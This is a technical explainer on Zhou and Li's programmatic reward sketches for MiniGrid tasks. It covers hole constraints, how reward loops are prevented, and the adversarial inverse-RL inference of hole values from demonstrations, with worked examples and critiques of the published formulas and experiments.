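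The agent observes only the environment, not the machine's internal state, so the same action in the same visible surroundings can earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier. An agent with memory can learn to tell such cases apart. Zhou and Li trained one type of agent with a recurrent memory and one without, and reported whichever did better in each task.

### KeyCorridor: an advance on the key reward

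The hard part of KeyCorridor is finding the key. The agent has to open doors to find it, but only some doors lead anywhere useful. If every opening earned a fixed reward, the agent could collect more by opening doors than by continuing with the task. Without any reward for opening doors, it would have no guidance in its search. A designer could plan the route and write it into the reward, but that takes a lot of work and the plan fails on a different map.

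Zhou and Li treat door openings as an advance on the reward for finding the key. Their sketch has eight holes:

| Hole | Event |
|---|---|
| ?1 | Picking up the target |
| ?2 | Picking up the key for the first time |
| ?3 | Dropping the key after using it |
| ?4 | Unlocking the door |
| ?5 | Opening a door |
| ?6 | Dropping the key before using it |
| ?7 | Picking up the key again after using it |
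| ?8 | Closing a door |

Under the guard described earlier, the n-th opening before the agent finds the key earns ?5 only if

?2 + n(?8 − ?5) > 0

When the agent picks up the key, it receives ?2 minus everything it has already earned for opening doors. (The appendix prints ?3 as the amount per opening in this subtraction, but ?3 is the reward for dropping the used key, so the intended hole must be ?5.)

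Suppose finding the key is worth 1, opening a door 0.2 and closing one −0.1. The condition is then 1 − 0.3n > 0:

| Door opening | 1 − 0.3n | Reward for opening | Left for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Three openings earn a reward, leaving 0.4 for the key. Without discounting, the rewards for the openings and the key total 1, whether the agent finds the key behind the first door or the tenth. Rewarding openings gives the agent part of that total earlier.

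The condition includes the closing penalty so that the remainder is always larger than what the agent would lose by closing every door it had earned a reward for opening. In the example, that loss is 0.3 and the remainder is 0.4. Without the penalty, the condition would be 1 − 0.2n > 0, which would allow a fourth opening and leave only 0.2 for the key.

Opening and closing the same door earns 0.1 at first, but the agent loses the 0.2 when it finds the key, so closing the door leaves it with a loss of 0.1. An agent that never finds the key can collect at most three of these rewards. Zhou and Li also mention the constraint ?8 + ?5 ≤ 0, which would stop each round from earning a net reward from the start, but they don't list it among the constraints for this sketch.

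After the agent has found the key, the same scheme applies to the doors it opens on the way to the locked one, and the advance comes out of the unlocking reward ?4.

For the 2021 program, Zhou and Li describe a limit on the rewards for opening doors but no deduction from the key reward. Without a deduction, and with the values above, an agent that opened three doors before picking up the key would earn 1.6, compared with 1.2 for one that found it behind the first door, so the agent would have a reason to delay picking up the key. The program does prevent repeated rewards for the same door by storing each door's position relative to the agent's starting point and rewarding only new positions.

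In both versions, the hole values determine how many openings can earn a reward. That number stays the same on a larger map, so Zhou and Li expect the reward to carry over only if the number of doors does not change much.

### ObstructedMaze: rewards assigned in hindsight

ObstructedMaze is the hardest of the three tasks. Most rooms are locked, a green ball blocks each locked door, and the keys are inside grey boxes. The agent has to pick up a blue ball in one of the locked rooms. It can carry only one object at a time, so it has to put down a key to move a ball and then go back for the key. The sketch therefore cannot treat every drop as a mistake.

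The machine has only three internal states: the start, "after seeing the target" and the end. Once the agent has seen the target, only picking up the target and picking up or dropping a key affect the reward. Nearly all the detail concerns the search before that point.

While it searches, the agent earns provisional rewards for opening a box, picking up a ball, picking up a key, dropping a ball and dropping a key. The limit on these rewards is similar to the one in KeyCorridor, except that the budget is now the unlocking reward ?5. Each rewarded action subtracts its own reward plus the size of the penalty for a useless move from this budget, and the agent earns no more provisional rewards once the budget runs out. The counters reset to 0 after each unlocking.

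It is hard to tell at the time whether one of these actions was useful. Opening a box helps only if the key inside fits a door the agent goes on to open. Zhou and Li therefore add a hindsight block that runs whenever the agent unlocks a door. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the previous time the agent unlocked a door.
2. It sets the provisional rewards since then to 0.
3. It assigns rewards to the actions that made this unlocking possible: opening the box with the matching key, the last pick-up of the ball that blocked the door, the last drop of a ball and the last pick-up of the matching key.

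For example, suppose the agent unlocks a red door at step 28 after these actions:

| Step | Action | Rewarded after the unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Opens a box containing a blue key | No |
| 9 | Opens a box containing the red key | Yes |
| 12 | Picks up the red key | No |
| 20 | Drops the red key | No |
| 21 | Picks up the ball in front of the red door | Yes |
| 23 | Drops the ball | Yes |
| 26 | Picks up the red key again | Yes |

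The first pick-up of the red key loses its reward because only the last pick-up before the agent unlocks the door counts. An agent that eventually opens the door therefore gains nothing by picking up the same key repeatedly.

This block goes beyond the definition of a symbolic reward machine, which produces a reward only for the latest step. Zhou and Li assume that the machine can also change the rewards in the replay buffer, where the training algorithm stores the agent's past experience. The algorithm has to wait for these corrections before it updates the agent, or the agent will learn from the provisional rewards.

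Zhou and Li also wrote two machines without the hindsight block, and these trained agents better in a larger maze. One of them caps the total reward for opening and unlocking doors at ?2, the reward for finding the target. After that, no search action earns anything.

### Sign constraints and relational constraints

The designer's conditions on the holes come in two kinds. A sign constraint says whether one hole is a reward or a penalty, while a relational constraint compares several holes. The appendices to Zhou and Li's two papers contain the following lists:

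| Task | Sign constraints | Relational constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Door-Key | ?3 ≤ 0 | No hole exceeds ?1. None of ?3, ?4 and ?5 exceeds ?2. ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0 (as printed) |
| KeyCorridor | ?2, ?3, ?4, ?5 ≥ 0. ?8 ≤ 0 | No hole exceeds ?1. ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2. ?2 + ?6 ≤ 0. ?3 + ?7 ≤ 0 |
| ObstructedMaze | ?4, ?6, ?7, ?8, ?9, ?12 ≥ 0. ?3 ≤ 0 | No hole exceeds ?1. ?2 ≥ ?4 + ?5 − 2·?3. ?5 ≥ ?6 + … + ?10. ?11 + ?12 ≤ 0 |

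Only the constraints on sums, such as ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 in Door-Key and ?3 + ?7 ≤ 0 in KeyCorridor, prevent reward loops. Sign constraints alone would allow a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key and a penalty of 0.1 for dropping it, so the agent would gain 0.4 each time it did both. Making the final goal worth more than any other event doesn't prevent loops either, because a loop can collect smaller rewards many times. In the Door-Key example, the goal was worth 1, twice as much as any other event, and cycling still earned more reward in total.

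Other relational constraints keep the limits in the guards workable. In KeyCorridor, ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2 makes the key reward large enough to cover the first door opening. If the hand-set values from the earlier KeyCorridor comparison follow the same numbering, they violate this constraint before and after the revision. In ObstructedMaze, the reward for unlocking a door must be at least the total reward for doing each of the five search actions once.

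For KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li also tested a weaker list that constrains only the signs of the holes. The full list implies all of these sign constraints. For example, ?2 ≥ 0 and ?2 + ?6 ≤ 0 together mean that ?6 cannot be positive. The full list also excludes assignments that the weaker list allows, possibly including good ones.

All of these inequalities compare holes with each other or with 0, so they limit the proportions between rewards but not their overall size. If the designer multiplies every value in an acceptable assignment by ten, the assignment stays acceptable. The guards still behave the same way, so the completed reward becomes ten times as large. Setting every hole to 0 also satisfies all three lists, so the demonstrations have to rule out that assignment as well as determine the scale.

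One Door-Key constraint appears to have the wrong sign. Zhou and Li label it "Mildly penalize door toggling" and explain that it limits the penalty for closing the door, but they print it as ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0. Since ?3 is negative, this requires the penalty to be at least as large as the unlocking reward. Unless the two are equal, ?3 + ?2 is below 0, and line 6 of the program cancels the penalty the first time the agent closes the door. Closing the door is then never penalized, and the value of ?3 has no effect on the reward.

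With the sign reversed, the constraint becomes ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0, so the penalty for closing the door can be at most as large as the reward for unlocking it, which matches the explanation. The reversed constraint also keeps the unlocking reward, and therefore the goal reward, from being negative, which no other constraint on the Door-Key list does. As printed, the list allows a reward of −1 for reaching the goal and −2 for everything else.

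The version that Zhou and Li published in the AAAI conference proceedings does not settle the question. It has no appendix, and its only table of constraints contains just two rules, that no hole exceeds ?1 and that ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0. The appendix to the paper on symbolic reward machines repeats ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0. Anyone reusing the sketch should reverse the sign.

That second appendix contains a similar slip. Its sign-only list for ObstructedMaze includes both ?3 ≤ 0 and ?3 ≥ 0, so the penalty for a useless move could only be 0.

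### Deciding what to fix, leave open and constrain

These sketches suggest a working order for a new task.

1. Write down what the environment forces. An agent cannot unlock a door without the key, and no demonstration is needed to learn that. Put such facts into the internal states or the guards, where inference cannot change them.

2. For each stage, list the event that completes it, the events that undo it and the actions that waste time. Fix a reward at 0 if the event no longer matters, as with the key after unlocking in Door-Key. Leave the other amounts open.

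3. Use one hole for events that should be worth the same. KeyCorridor uses ?5 for opening a door both before and after the agent finds the key. Every extra hole is another number for the demonstrations to determine.

4. Decide whether any limit should depend on a hole. If the designer knows that three door openings are enough, the number 3 can go straight into the program, and the reward may remain a weighted sum that simpler methods can handle. A hole belongs in a guard when the right limit depends on the size of another reward.

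5. Give each hole a sign if there is no doubt about it. If a designer can't say whether an event is good or bad, the sign should stay open. Dropping a key is a mistake in Door-Key and a necessary step in ObstructedMaze.

6. Look for sequences of events that the agent can repeat, such as dropping and picking up an object or closing and opening a door. Add up the rewards for one round. If the agent never needs to repeat the sequence, require the sum to be at most 0. If some repetition is useful, as in a search, use a counter in a guard and take the rewards out of a later milestone.

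7. Add rankings between milestones only where a wrong order would clearly cause harm. They exclude many assignments at once, and the designer's guess about them may be no better than a guess about the numbers.

8. Before running the inference, try the constraints on a few assignments by hand. A sensible assignment should pass, one with a known loop should fail, and every hole should affect the reward under at least some permitted values. With 0.5 for unlocking the door and −0.1 for closing it, the printed Door-Key constraint fails this check immediately, because 0.4 is not at most 0.

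## Inferring the holes from demonstrations

Once the designer has written a sketch and its constraints, the next step is to find hole values that explain the demonstrations. In a small enough task, this takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### A calculation with three trajectories

Suppose an agent in Door-Key can produce only three trajectories. It can finish the task, it can fiddle with the key (pick up, drop, pick up, drop, pick up), or it can do nothing. Reaching the goal earns 1, and unlocking the door and picking up the key earn 0.5 each. The open question is ?5, the reward for dropping the key. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is its return:

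| Trajectory | R if ?5 = −0.1 | exp(R) | Probability | R if ?5 = −0.5 | exp(R) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.74 |
| Fiddle with the key | 1.3 | 3.67 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

A demonstration of finishing is 1.2 times as probable under the second assignment, with a penalty of 0.5, as under the first, with a penalty of 0.1. Ten independent demonstrations of finishing are together about 6 times as probable under the second, so they favour the penalty of 0.5.

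The return for finishing is the same in both cases. The second assignment does better only because it lowers the return of something the expert did not do. An inference method therefore needs examples of other behaviour as well as demonstrations. Even then, the answer may not be unique, since *PAGAR* (2023) points out that many rewards can fit even unlimited demonstrations.

### Why the calculation does not scale

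The table lists every possible trajectory. MiniGrid has seven actions, so a 50-step episode allows about 10⁴² action sequences, which is too many to sum exp(R) over.

Trying both values is easy when there is only one hole with two candidates. With eight or twelve holes, a designer would normally follow the gradient of the likelihood, but cannot when the holes are inside guards, as the door-closing rule showed.

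There may also be no assignment to the holes that matches the expert. Zhou and Li define the ideal solution as a completed reward that gives every trajectory the same probability as the expert does. No assignment achieves this for the Door-Key sketch. A trajectory that goes straight to the key and one that first wanders around the room trigger the same events and earn the same return, so the model makes them equally likely, but an expert almost always goes straight to the key.

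Zhou and Li therefore settle for a weaker goal. They look for the hole assignment that makes it hardest for a discriminator to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those the completed reward favours.

### The 2021 algorithm

Their 2021 algorithm trains three neural networks together:

- The agent's policy, π_A, chooses actions.
- The neural reward, f(s, a), gives a high value to actions typical of the expert.
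- The sampler, q, stores a probability distribution over hole assignments.

The sampler outputs a mean and a variance for each hole, which define a Gaussian distribution with no correlation between holes. Its input is always the same list of 20 ones, so the network indirectly stores a few numbers. For Door-Key, these are five means, five variances and one extra constant, explained below. The means form the most likely hole assignment.

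Each round of the algorithm has six steps:

1. The agent plays m episodes with its current policy.
2. The sampler's means fill the holes, and the completed reward scores the episodes.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the agent's policy using these scores.
4. The sampler draws 16 hole assignments, and each of the 16 completed rewards scores the same episodes.
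5. The neural reward changes so that the discriminator makes fewer mistakes.
6. The sampler shifts towards hole assignments that cause more mistakes.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the sampler's means and the trained policy.

**The discriminator.** Let h be a hole assignment, r_h(t) the reward it gives at step t, and R_h(τ) the sum of those rewards over a trajectory τ. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that step t came from the expert is

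D_h(t) = exp(f(s_t, a_t)) / (exp(f(s_t, a_t)) + exp(r_h(t)))

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at that step. AIRL uses the same formula with the agent's action probability, π(a|s), in place of exp(r_h(t)). Zhou and Li thus treat the reward for an action as the logarithm of its probability. When f is larger than r_h, the estimate is above 0.5.

The score of a hole assignment measures how badly the discriminator does:

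J(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h) · Σₜ log D_h(t) + mean over demonstrations of Σₜ log(1 − D_h(t))

The first part of J(h) covers the agent's episodes τ₁ to τ_m, weighted by wᵢ(h), and is high when the discriminator classifies the agent's steps as the expert's. The second part is high when the discriminator classifies the expert's steps as the agent's. Averaging J(h) over the sampler's distribution gives the generative objective, J_gen(q).

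Raising the reward for an event increases the second part if experts trigger the event. It decreases the first part if the agent triggers it, for any given set of weights. While the agent seldom unlocks the door, the demonstrations therefore push the unlocking reward up. Dropping an unused key appears only in the agent's episodes, so its reward goes down. The neural reward trains on the opposite objective, with D_h and 1 − D_h swapped. (Where the paper prints that objective, one numerator has f instead of exp(f).)

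**Importance weights.** The first part of J(h) should use trajectories that are typical of the hole assignment under test. Zhou and Li define their probabilities as

p(τ|h) = p(τ) · exp(R_h(τ)) / Z_h

where p(τ) is the contribution of the environment's own randomness and Z_h is the sum of p(τ) · exp(R_h(τ)) over all trajectories. (The paper's definition of Z_h includes p(τ) twice, but its proofs use it once.) Producing such trajectories directly would mean training 16 new agents in every round. Zhou and Li instead reuse the current agent's episodes and weight each one by how much more typical it is of h than of the agent:

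wᵢ(h) = [exp(R_h(τᵢ)) / π_A(τᵢ)] / Σⱼ [exp(R_h(τⱼ)) / π_A(τⱼ)]

Here π_A(τ) is the product of the agent's action probabilities along the trajectory. The technique is called self-normalised importance sampling, because dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1 and removes the unknown Z_h.

For the three trajectories in the table with ?5 = −0.5, suppose the agent finishes the task in 10% of its episodes, fiddles with the key in 30% and does nothing in 60%. In a batch of ten episodes with exactly those proportions, the finishing episode has a weight of 7.39/0.1 = 73.9 before normalisation, each fiddling episode has 5.5 and each idle one has 1.7. After normalisation, the finishing episode's weight is 0.74, which matches its probability in the table.

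Real batches rarely match the agent's behavior this closely. About one batch in three contains no finishing episode, and the estimate is then 0 however large the goal reward is. With two finishing episodes, three fiddling and five idle, the estimate is 0.86. Long episodes make the problem worse because π_A(τ) is a product of one probability per step. If the agent's action probabilities are 10% higher at each step of one 50-step episode than of another, their weights differ by a factor of 117, so a single episode can dominate the batch.

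Zhou and Li prove that a version of this estimate with separate batches for the numerator and denominator becomes more reliable as m grows. Their guarantee depends on the square of the smallest probability the agent gives to any trajectory. If each of seven actions has at least a 1% chance at every step, that minimum could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a 50-step episode, and the guarantee would need something like 10²⁰⁰ episodes to be informative. This is a worst case, but it means a designer can't use the theorem to choose a batch size.

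Guided cost learning, an earlier IRL method, uses similar weights. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it draws trajectories from a mixture of the agent's policy and an approximation of the expert's behaviour. Successful episodes then appear in the batch from the start. Zhou and Li draw trajectories only from the agent, so early batches may contain few successes or none.

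The formula for p(τ|h) is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes the same limitation for the plain exponential model and uses a separate formula for random environments. Zhou and Li multiply in the environment's probabilities, but this does not fully solve the problem.

The primer explains why with the example of a risky shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. Suppose the safe route earns 1, a successful shortcut 3 and a failed one −100. The model gives a successful shortcut a weight of 0.5 × exp(3) ≈ 10.0, the safe route exp(1) ≈ 2.7, and a failed shortcut almost zero. It therefore puts the probability of a successful shortcut at 0.79, although no policy can succeed more than half the time. Under this model, the agent can in effect choose to be lucky, so an expert who sensibly takes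 the safe route looks like someone who does not value the goal much.

Moves in the MiniGrid tasks are deterministic, but the layout changes from one episode to the next. The model treats an easy layout as if the agent could have chosen it. The weights compare episodes from different layouts directly, so an episode can gain influence because its layout was easy.

A sketch needs positive rewards for good events, but rewards treated as log-probabilities can't be positive, because probabilities are at most 1. Zhou and Li therefore have the sampler also output log ẑ, the logarithm of a learned normaliser, and replace r_h(t) with r_h(t) − log ẑ everywhere in J(h). The agent still trains on r_h(t).

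For example, suppose an expert takes 50 steps and the log-probability of each action averages −0.5, for a total of −25. If the completed reward gives this trajectory a return of 2, log ẑ has to be 27/50 = 0.54 to make the totals match.

Zhou and Li leave the normaliser out of the agent's reward because it is a constant, but subtracting a constant at every step changes how trajectories of different lengths compare. In this example, a ten-step detour lowers the total reward by 5.4 during inference, which is more than the reward for the whole task. For the agent, the same detour only delays later rewards, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces those by about 10%. The reward used in inference therefore differs from the one the agent receives. The primer describes a related bias in IRL programs that ignore what happens after an episode ends, and recommends testing in environments where every episode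 has the same length. MiniGrid doesn't meet this condition, because its episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds.

### Updating the sampler

The sampler has to move towards better hole assignments without differentiating the program. Zhou and Li do this with the score-function gradient, which they call the logarithmic trick. Let φ stand for the sampler's parameters and h₁ to h_K for the K hole assignments it draws. Then

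∇J_gen ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ J(hₖ) · ∇ log q(hₖ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to φ. The program only has to produce a score for each draw. The gradient comes from the Gaussian, whose formula is known.

Suppose ?5 is the only hole, its mean is −0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.2. For the mean, ∇ log q(h) is (h − mean) / variance. Let the two draws be −0.1 and −0.5, and use the log-probability of finishing from the first table as a simple score. The scores are −0.490 and −0.306, and the gradient is

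(5 × −0.490 + (−5) × −0.306) / 2 ≈ −0.46

The mean moves down, towards the better of the two draws.

With few draws, the direction can also be wrong. If the draws are −0.4 and −0.5, the scores are −0.342 and −0.306, and the gradient is about +1.2. The mean then moves up, although lower values score better, because both scores are negative and the formula pushes the mean away from both draws. Subtracting the batch's average score first gives the right direction here. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use such a correction, but the formula that Zhou and Li give does not include it.

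The full objective for the sampler comes from Bayes' rule. Before any demonstrations, every hole assignment that satisfies the symbolic constraint c is equally plausible, and all others have probability 0. Zhou and Li then condition on the discriminator getting its labels wrong and look for the Gaussian closest to the resulting posterior. They do this by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

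ELBO(q) = J_gen(q) + H(q) + J_c(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the sampler's distribution, which is larger when the variances are larger. Without this term, little would keep the distribution from concentrating on a single assignment. J_c(q) is the average logarithm of the prior probability, and it encodes the constraint.

### Enforcing the constraints

Taken literally, the constraint term makes the ELBO useless. A Gaussian gives some probability to every real number, so there is always some chance that a draw breaks the constraint. Such draws have prior probability 0 and log probability minus infinity, so J_c is minus infinity for every setting of the sampler.

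Zhou and Li replace the term with a penalty that looks only at the sampler's means. They first write each inequality in the form u(h) ≤ 0. For ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, u is simply ?4 + ?5. The penalty for one inequality is

log(1 + exp(max(u, 0)))

If the means satisfy the inequality, the penalty is a constant log 2, so it has no effect on the gradient. If ?4 = 0.5 and ?5 = −0.1, u is 0.4 and the penalty rises to 0.91, with a slope of 0.60 that pushes both values down. The penalty is differentiable, so the sampler can follow its gradient directly, without noise from random draws.

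Zhou and Li multiply the penalty by 10⁸ to penalise violations heavily. With their step size of 0.0003, a plain gradient step applied directly to the means in this example would change each mean by about 18,000. An implementation therefore needs an optimiser that rescales or limits large gradients.

When only the means are checked, individual draws can still violate the constraint. For example, if the means are 0.3 for ?4 and −0.4 for ?5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the means satisfy the constraint but about 36% of the draws do not. The algorithm still scores those draws and uses them to update the sampler. The agent is less affected because it trains only on the means, but these can also violate the constraint until the penalty corrects them. A designer who draws more rewards from the finished sampler should check each one.

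For simple inequalities, a change of variables avoids the problem. If the sampler draws ?4 and another number x, and the program sets ?5 = −?4 − exp(x), every draw satisfies ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0.

### The 2022 hierarchical Bayesian method

The 2021 discriminator contains the program, so the algorithm needs weights for whole trajectories. In 2022, Zhou and Li removed the program from the discriminator. In their version, the neural reward is trained to recognise expert behaviour, and the sampler searches for hole values that make the program's rewards resemble the neural ones.

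They reach this arrangement by adding a layer between the program and the discriminator, which is what makes the method hierarchical. A hole assignment determines the program's rewards, random noise blurs them, and the discriminator judges each trajectory from the blurred rewards. Computing the result exactly would mean averaging over every possible blurred sequence. Zhou and Li draw blurred versions of the neural reward f instead and subtract a penalty for the difference between f and the program. The resulting objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the discriminator classifies everything correctly:

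maximise over f: J_adv(f) − J_soft(q, f)

J_adv is the usual adversarial objective, with a mean over demonstrations and a mean over the agent's episodes:

J_adv(f) = mean of Σₜ log D_ε (demonstrations) + mean of Σₜ log(1 − D_ε) (agent)

D_ε(s, a) = exp(f(s, a) + ε) / (exp(f(s, a) + ε) + π_A(a|s))

The noise ε comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the algorithm averages J_adv over it. Apart from the noise, the discriminator is the same as AIRL's. Zhou and Li show that with the noise there is still an equilibrium where the agent behaves like the expert and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

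J_soft measures the mismatch between the program and the neural reward. Up to a constant factor, it is the average over the sampler's draws, the demonstrations and the agent's episodes of

Σₜ (r_h(t) − c − f(s_t, a_t))²

The sampler also outputs a constant c, which serves the same purpose as the normaliser in the 2021 algorithm and is unrelated to the symbolic constraint. The agent still receives r_h(t) without c.

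The squared error follows if the noise at each step is independent, but Zhou and Li describe a single noise value shared by a whole trajectory. With shared noise, the divergence they start from would be infinite unless the two reward sequences differed by a constant, so the squared error is best seen as a sensible choice of loss that their model does not strictly imply. The printed algorithm also adds the gradient of J_soft when it updates f and the sampler, which would increase the mismatch. The text describes J_soft as a loss to minimise, so an implementation should subtract its gradient.

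In the rest of the loop, the agent trains on the sampler's means, the sampler draws 16 hole assignments and follows the score-function gradient, and the same relaxed penalty enforces the constraints. An entropy term with a weight of 0.01 keeps the variances from collapsing.

| | 2021 algorithm | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator compares f with | The program's reward | The agent's action probability |
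| A hole assignment scores well if | The discriminator makes mistakes | The program's rewards are close to f |
| Weights for whole trajectories | Needed | Not needed |
| Gradient for the holes | Score function | Score function |
| Constraints | Penalty on the means | Penalty on the means |

### What the neural target measures

Without trajectory weights, one lucky episode can no longer dominate a batch. Inferring the holes also becomes an ordinary fitting problem. If no hole appears in a guard, the problem is linear regression, and for any fixed f a designer could solve it exactly without a sampler.

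But the quality of the completed reward now depends on the network f, which changes every round. At first the network has learned little about the expert, so the sampler fits hole values to the network's errors. The network is also reliable only in situations that the demonstrations or the agent's episodes have covered.

Even a perfect f would give the expert's advantage rather than its reward. At the equilibrium, f(s, a) is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. As the primer explains, this equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the expert would typically do in that state, counting all future rewards. The primer proves this only for environments where actions have deterministic outcomes. Unlike a reward, which measures what an event is worth, an advantage depends on the alternatives available at that moment.

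An invented example shows how this affects the holes. Suppose f has the following averages in Door-Key, and each event has its own hole that appears in no guard. The squared error is then smallest when each hole equals the average of f for its event minus the average for steps without an event:

| Kind of step | Average of f | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| No event | −0.8 | 0 |
| Picking up the key | −0.2 | 0.6 |
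| Dropping the key | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Unlocking the door | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reaching the goal | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Experts almost never drop the key before using it, so the fitted penalty for dropping it is large, and picking the key up and dropping it again loses 1.6 reward overall. An agent therefore can't gain reward by repeating this cycle, even though the method didn't use the constraint.

However, reaching the goal earns no more than unlocking the door. When the expert stands next to either one, the right action is almost certain, so f is close to 0 in both cases. Zhou and Li build f as a network that outputs log-probabilities, which are never positive, so no event in this example could earn more than 0.8. The values reflect how predictably the expert acts and reveal little about how much each milestone matters. If the goal should be worth clearly more than the other events, the designer must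 add a constraint that requires it, because the published constraint, that no hole exceeds ?1, allows a tie.

Steps without events also limit the fit, because the sketch gives them all the same value, while the network can learn that the expert turns left at a particular wall. Some error always remains, so we should not expect a low J_soft even from a good sketch. The penalty moves the program towards f, but it also moves f towards the program, which may blur what f has learned about the expert's individual moves.

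### Computational cost

Both algorithms score every episode under 16 hole assignments in every round. With 100 episodes, that would take 1,600 full runs of the sketch per round. Running the sketch with the holes still open, as described earlier, cuts this to 100.

This shortcut covers everything that does not depend on the holes, such as counting how often the agent opened a door or finding the box that contained the right key. In KeyCorridor, the number of door openings that earn a reward depends on the hole values, so the program must recompute it for each assignment. This takes only a little arithmetic once the program has counted the openings.

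Training the agent takes more computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the usual IRL loop turns the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into a long series of hard exploration problems, because it runs a full round of reinforcement learning for every change to the reward. Zhou and Li reduce this burden by giving the agent one policy update per round, with four passes over the latest data, instead of training it to completion. As a result, the agent always lags behind the current hole values. The importance weights in the 2021 algorithm correct for this lag but introduce the variance described above.

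The training run also produces a trained agent, which may be all a designer with only one task needs. But changing a guard or a constraint usually means repeating the whole run, just as tuning rewards by hand requires training a new agent to test each revision.

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng and Garcia (2022) tried to speed up inference by replacing the two nested loops with a single one. They warn that some methods save time by estimating the reward less accurately, which makes it harder to predict good behaviour when the environment changes. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to reuse a completed reward in a larger maze.

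The loop was still a bottleneck in 2026. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the loop by extracting a training signal for the reward directly from the demonstrations, then training each component once, in sequence. A method like this could in principle supply the neural target for a sketch. The designer would compute the target once, fit the holes to it by squared error, and could try a different guard or constraint without training another agent. Zhou and Li's 2022 method already separates these two stages mathematically, but the combination appears to be untested. It would also lose the information about a learner's mistakes that the inference currently gets from the agent's episodes, since a demonstration of finishing the task doesn't include mistakes such as dropping a key.

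## Testing the completed reward

After inference fills the holes, the designer has to check whether agents trained on the completed reward learn the task, and whether they learn it faster than without it. All the published results come from two papers by Zhou and Li (2021 and 2022) and cover three MiniGrid tasks: Door-Key, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze.

### The experimental setup

The basic setup in both papers is a sketch, its constraints and 10 demonstrations. Inference runs in a small maze, either an 8×8 Door-Key, the smallest KeyCorridor used or a two-room ObstructedMaze. MiniGrid rearranges the objects and doors in every episode, and the agent sees at most the 7×7 tiles in front of it, so it cannot succeed by memorising one route.

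Agents train on the completed reward, but Zhou and Li plot the default reward the agents earn, which is at most 1 per episode. They need this separate measure because a faulty completed reward would give high scores to faulty behaviour. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses Door-Key, lists step penalties among the features of its MiniGrid tasks, so the default reward is not quite a success rate. An average of 0.8 can mean that the agent always succeeds but slowly, or that it sometimes fails.

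The experiments measure efficiency by the number of frames, meaning the agent's interactions with the environment. This count excludes the time spent scoring each episode under 16 hole assignments and the designer's time.

The experiments use two learning algorithms, PPO and AGAC. PPO is the standard one. AGAC, from *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* (2021), adds a second network that learns to predict the agent's actions. It encourages the agent to act in ways this network did not predict, so the agent keeps trying new things even when it earns no reward. AGAC had the best published results on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze when Zhou and Li wrote their first paper.

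Both papers report their results as learning curves without giving the number of training runs, whereas *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards* averages over five random seeds. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so a large gap between curves in Zhou and Li's results, such as one method succeeding while another learns nothing, is more trustworthy than a modest difference in learning speed.

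### Does it beat the default reward?

Writing a sketch is only worthwhile if the completed reward beats the default reward. In all three small mazes, agents trained on Zhou and Li's inferred rewards reached high returns in fewer frames than agents trained on the default reward, with either PPO or AGAC as the learner. These counts include the frames used during inference, because the agent trains while the hole values are still changing.

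In ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li reduced PPO's rewards according to how often the agent had already visited a state in the same episode, as AGAC also does. This encourages exploration, but it also shrinks the gain from repeating the same actions in the same place, so the result doesn't show that the sketch and its constraints would prevent reward loops by themselves.

They also ran RIDE, an exploration method that rewards actions with a large effect on the agent's surroundings, and its score stayed near zero. This result is odd in the 8×8 Door-Key, because plain PPO learned that task from the default reward without an exploration bonus. RIDE may have needed different settings or more frames, so its failure is weak evidence about exploration methods in general.

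KeyCorridor is still a hard test. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) uses a version of it because random exploration is unlikely ever to reach a reward. But AGAC is no longer a recent baseline. *DEIR* (2023) reports an exploration method that handles difficult MiniGrid variants where four earlier methods either failed to find the best path or needed a prohibitive number of episodes. A repeat of the comparison today should include a newer exploration method, such as DEIR's.

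### Does it beat neural imitation methods?

The second comparison is with methods that use the same demonstrations but no sketch. Zhou and Li chose GAIL and GAN-GCL, an adversarial version of guided cost learning, and report returns close to zero for both in all three tasks.

These baselines were likely to fail for a reason unrelated to programs. In *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020) studied environments where every episode has a new layout. If the expert's demonstrations cover ten layouts, a discriminator can learn to recognise those layouts and ignore how anyone behaves in them. It then classifies an agent in a new layout as a non-expert however well the agent plays, so the reward doesn't help the agent learn.

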